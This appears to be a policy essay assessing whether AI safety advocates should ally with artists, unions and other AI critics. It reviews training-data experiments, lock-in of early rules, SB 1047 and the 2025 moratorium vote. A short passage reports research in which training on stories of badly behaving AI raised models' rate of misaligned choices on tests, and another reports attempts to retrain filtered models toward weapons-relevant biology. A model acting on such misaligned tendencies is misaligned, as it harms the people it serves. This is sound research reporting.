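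### Models that never saw the modern web

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford have since built a language model very like the one in the thought experiment. The model, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026), has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because of the copyright term.

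Barnett was right that it would be odd. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reprints talkie's sample advice to a gentleman caller, which is to send up his card and not to visit more than once a fortnight in winter. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answer to a question about 2026 describes a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

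Levine and colleagues measured how training on old text affected Talkie's performance by comparing it with a "modern twin", which had the same design and used the same amount of computing but was trained on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well at basic language understanding and numeracy. Part of the remaining gap may come from poorly transcribed scans. In a separate experiment using equal amounts of computing, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

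Programming ability suffered far more. Given a few examples of Python code, models trained on the old text could solve only trivial problems, mostly with one-line solutions. This counts against the idea that limits on data would mainly hurt alignment, although a real copyright law would leave plenty of openly licensed code available.

Talkie's post-training is most relevant to Jsevillamol's view. The team could not use modern chat transcripts without spoiling the experiment, so it made the first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. It then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. The average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. As Jsevillamol would expect, feedback did a lot to make a model trained on old text helpful. But the feedback came from Claude, which was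 trained on modern text and would not exist in its present form if Barnett's imagined law had always applied.

Pope could also cite talkie as support. Levine and colleagues warn that it reflects the culture and values of its sources and can give offensive answers. A model that learns values by imitation learns them from whoever wrote the text. But following instructions is only a small part of alignment, and the team does not report testing whether talkie is harder to align than its twin.

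They plan a larger version and estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text for it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a month before Barnett wrote. Even the strictest law he imagined might therefore have allowed the AI of his day, after some delay, while ruling out much of what came later.

Barnett's imagined law would also allow permissively licensed text of any age. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including modern research papers, code and encyclopedia articles. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. The models were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar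 computing budgets. This shows that a company obeying Barnett's law could sell a chatbot whose knowledge doesn't stop in the 1920s. It doesn't show that openly licensed text could support a frontier system, because the Llama models were small and dated from 2023.

### Limits chosen for safety

Other researchers have removed text from training data to make models safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out writing about biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous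 information supplied in a prompt.

That experiment concerns misuse by people, whereas Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the model's own behaviour. They trained models of the same size on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents in which AI behaves well cut the rate of misaligned choices on their tests from 45% to 9%, and adding documents in which it behaves badly raised the rate. Post-training weakened but did not remove these effects.

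In both studies, the choice of text changed what kind of model came out, which supports Barnett's comparison of data to a sculptor. They also show that limiting data can help if someone picks the text for its effect on safety. Copyright restrictions would exclude text based on who owns it and how old it is. They would remove a recent novel about kindness but keep a dangerous US government paper on pathogens, because US government works are in the public domain.

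Such a law would still let developers do most of what these researchers did. They could filter whatever text remained, and because the documents that made the models in the second study behave better were synthetic, a company could write its own without asking novelists for permission. If companies can produce the text that alignment needs, copyright is a much smaller obstacle than Barnett supposed. However, the models that write synthetic documents learned to write from the modern text that his imagined law would forbid.

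## Lock-in, waiting and the politics of a broad coalition

Barnett's fourth premise is that legislators would find it hard to repeal a limit on training data, even if it hurt alignment. An early mistake might therefore still be in force when it mattered most.

### How long early rules last

John Maxwell wrote on the EA Forum that he saw no good arguments for this premise. He expected that building a coalition to pass one law would make the next law easier to pass. Barnett agreed, but only about laws of a similar kind. As an example of lock-in, he imagined that neo-luddite pressure led the government to hire people who cared only about jobs to oversee AI risks. He thought it would be much harder to replace them all with people who worry about extinction than to hire the right people in the first place.

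Maxwell answered that safety advocates who joined the artists' campaign early might get some of their own people hired. He also thought the artists had decent odds of winning even if safety advocates opposed them, and that Barnett was reasoning as if he were president. This is a serious objection, because the risk of a badly staffed agency is a reason to stay out of the campaign only if joining would make the agency more likely. If the agency would be created anyway, safety advocates who stay out lose a chance to influence who runs it.

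The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with transparency and testing requirements that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had championed. By late 2025, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the law. The Trump administration had already rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

Early rules are evidently less permanent than Barnett feared. But he worried that poor rules would be hard to replace with better ones, and weakening a law is easier than replacing it because nobody has to agree on a substitute. The EU is loosening its AI Act but keeping the basic structure. Industry could weaken well-aimed rules in the same way, so the EU's example offers little reassurance to people waiting for such rules.

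Some American bills would create lock-in on purpose. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The audits cover roughly the right AI, the most advanced systems, but a state that thought of a better rule in the second year would still have to wait for the freeze to end.

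Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, share Barnett's belief in lock-in but draw the opposite lesson. They warn that AI policy will become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settle, and conclude that people with different worries about AI should cooperate while policy is still flexible. They also think that adapting existing rules to new problems, though second best, is often better than waiting for new ones.

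### The chances that came

Barnett expected that people who waited would get better chances to regulate AI explicitly because of extinction risk. The first sign of this came within six months, in May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

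California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

Chances to regulate AI came faster in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment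 on Capitol Hill*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted in September that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside his own company. The Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

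Barnett correctly predicted that there would be chances to pass AI laws. The resulting laws mostly require disclosure, and none stops a company from building a system it can't control. Still, safety advocates lost little by refusing to join the artists, because the artists' campaign didn't win limits on training data either.

He was less clearly right that extinction would become a common worry. The worry is now common among AI company staff, and some senators share it. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*).

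### Does the five-year exception apply?

The five years in Barnett's exception end in December 2027 if counted from his post. Someone deciding today would more naturally count from today, which moves the end to late 2031.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models could succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These were mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate until the end of 2027, it will reach roughly 350 hours, or two months of full-time work.

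The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points to a much later date. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

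These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model could do two months of programming and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager. Barnett never defined "very powerful", so it isn't clear which measure he would use. An AI that could do AI research by itself might be dangerous well before it beat professionals at every desk job, so 2050 is a poor guide to when the exception should start. METR's trend makes it hard to rule out such a system by 2031, though it doesn't show that one will exist by 2027.

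The exception is also all-or-nothing, though people's beliefs about timelines come in degrees. Someone who sees a 30% chance of very powerful AI by 2031 can't easily tell whether it applies. They have to weigh the time a poor rule might gain if AI develops quickly against the harm it might do if AI develops slowly.

No proposal today passes the stricter "only chance" test in Barnett's summary. Congress has several bills on frontier AI before it, and an advocate who wants action soon would do better to work for those than for a county's data center ban.

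### Bargaining from a weak position

Several people who replied to Barnett in 2022 thought he had misjudged how much choice safety advocates have. In the LessWrong thread under his post, Dzoldzaya wrote that they almost certainly can't choose which rules a government adopts. With luck they will have a say, but everyone else involved will want something different, and they will have to compromise. Dzoldzaya expected safety advocates to be outnumbered by unemployed creative workers but better organised. Dzoldzaya also thought some prominent critics might come to share the safety advocates' view, since a person who has lost a livelihood to AI may find it easier to see AI as a threat to everyone.

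Minh Nguyen, who had organised climate protests, suggested on the EA Forum that safety advocates take a decent policy proposal to the critics, explain how it would solve the critics' own problem, and see who agreed. If half refused, safety advocates could work with the other half. Nguyen expected opposition to AI to grow whatever safety advocates did, and thought it would produce bad laws without their input.

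Remmelt, another EA Forum commenter, rejected more of Barnett's assumptions. Remmelt argued that if nobody can make AGI safe in the long run, worrying about which data might help with alignment is a waste of effort. In Remmelt's view, people harmed by companies' expansion of AI should act together, whether the harm is to jobs, the environment or human survival. This follows if alignment is impossible, but Barnett was writing for people who hoped to solve it, and for them it matters which parts of AI development a rule slows down.

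Stix and Maas had already described how such an alliance might work. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement won't be resolved soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They had in mind scholars of AI's near-term and long-term effects, who already share an interest in careful policy. An alliance with a protest movement is harder to manage, but two later campaigns came close to one.

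### Hollywood and SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards of their own choosing against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic. Bargaining shaped the bill from the start, according to Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. The organisations that co-sponsored it were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Economic Security Project Action wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and the bill included one.

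SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, joined later. According to The Verge's report *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the union had never before backed an AI bill that wasn't directly about its own industry. On 24 September 2024, more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, published a letter asking Newsom to sign. They wrote that the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

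Not all of the performers feared a catastrophe. The comedian Adam Conover urged Newsom to sign the bill while calling much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff". The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, took this to show that the performers simply liked anything that hurt AI. Alexander got a similar impression from the union's own letter to the governor, but thought the later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk.

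Whatever their motives, the performers supported a safety bill without turning it into a jobs bill. Barnett's second premise was that people like them would propose the right rules only by coincidence, but safety advocates had already written this bill, so the performers didn't have to propose anything. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred union members to support it, much as Nguyen had recommended.

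The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Alexander didn't believe him and suspected that wealthy tech donors had influenced him. Earlier that month Newsom had signed two bills the union wanted on digital replicas of performers. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some felt he had "played them". The alliance hadn't weakened the bill's safety aim, but a politician could still satisfy the larger partner with separate bills and reject the one the smaller partner wanted.

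After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement, asked whether people who worry about extinction should join a "popular front" for a much bigger bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and hoped that the AI safety movement would remain friendly to technology. Alexander, who in 2022 had worried about losing friends at AI companies, now defended allies of convenience. He wrote that supporters had already watered down SB 1047 and the industry had fought it anyway.

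Wiblin's proposal for a combined bill is much closer to what Barnett opposed than SB 1047 was. Actors backed SB 1047, which was a safety bill, but a combined bill would also require safety advocates to back the other groups' rules, good or bad.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the Republican budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise with exceptions for child safety and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent (PBS). Blackburn then backed out and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)).

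The moratorium's opponents had many different reasons. The head of the Recording Industry Association of America thanked the senators for protecting artists (Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*). The Consumer Federation of America spoke for consumers and workers (*CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the amendment, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives much of the credit to Blackburn and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. PauseAI also took part, but Leicht considers its contribution tiny compared with Bannon's.

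Hardly anyone on that list was talking about extinction, but people worried about it still got what they needed. California was still free to pass SB 53, and did so less than three months later. The vote also did well by Barnett's standard, because it kept better rules possible. Allies who want to block something don't have to agree on what should replace it, so they have less to fight over.

If the compromise's exceptions for children and artists had satisfied the people defending those groups, the ban might have passed with nothing in it for safety. Opponents held together partly because they thought the exceptions were too weak. Cantwell said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" (IAPP).

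The win was also temporary, since the freeze on state laws came back a year later in the Obernolte and Trahan draft. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze, while a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They all opposed the draft, as they had the earlier freeze, but stronger audits might have satisfied the safety group without satisfying the unions.

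### Leicht and McCoy

Leicht published his case against a mass movement for AI safety in September 2025. He expected other causes to capture such a movement, because arguments about losing control of AI don't bring many people out to protest and organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment.

He also thought a movement would be stuck with its first demands. AI policy has to change with the technology to stay useful, but supporters tend to see new demands as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by then have been asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

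Leicht's remaining argument is about credibility, which Barnett had barely touched. He thinks the 2025 vote succeeded because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety funders build a movement, opponents can dismiss even spontaneous public concern as manufactured. Experts who work quietly with officials would also get the blame for whatever the protesters did.

There is some evidence for this last fear. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs, words he said he regretted. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and reportedly posted on the chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. But keeping artists and unions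 at a distance would not have prevented that kind of damage, because the suspect's writings were about extinction.

Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Leicht's caution is a kind of "anti-politics". Congress will legislate on AI, he told Transformer, and the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If safety advocates don't engage in politics, their concerns "will be left out". They can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who have votes. McCoy expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he regards as symptoms of unaccountable corporate power.

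McCoy is persuasive about power, but joining a coalition doesn't guarantee that the final bill will address every member's concerns. SB 1047 and the 2025 vote both had a definite aim that suited safety advocates before most of the allies joined. A general movement against AI would have to bargain over its aims after it formed, and the least popular concern would be the easiest to drop.

Leicht instead proposes separate groups, each speaking for a narrow constituency. His model is Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers, and for artists and copyright. This puts him at odds with Barnett, who singled out the artists' lobbyist as someone he wouldn't fund. The proposal is also in tension with Leicht's own warning, because opponents could call these groups fronts too if safety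 donors paid for them. The plan works best where a group already exists and has its own members, as SAG-AFTRA did.

Nguyen seems to have moved closer to Leicht. In late 2025 a Minh Nguyen told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation. He is apparently the same person, as he is also a former climate activist. He gave data centers' water use as an example of something the two sides couldn't agree on.

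The potential allies don't always agree with one another either. Building trades unions have often supported data centers, because their members construct them, while other unions are more worried about the jobs that AI will take. A coalition that demanded a ban on data center construction would lose some of the union members McCoy wants to recruit.

The Senate draft of September 2026 would strain such a coalition more than the 2025 vote did. It would create a power to block unsafe models, which safety advocates have wanted for years, but in exchange it would override state AI laws. If the override is broad enough, performers could lose the protections they won in California. Safety advocates would then have to decide whether to support the draft without the allies who helped them in 2024.
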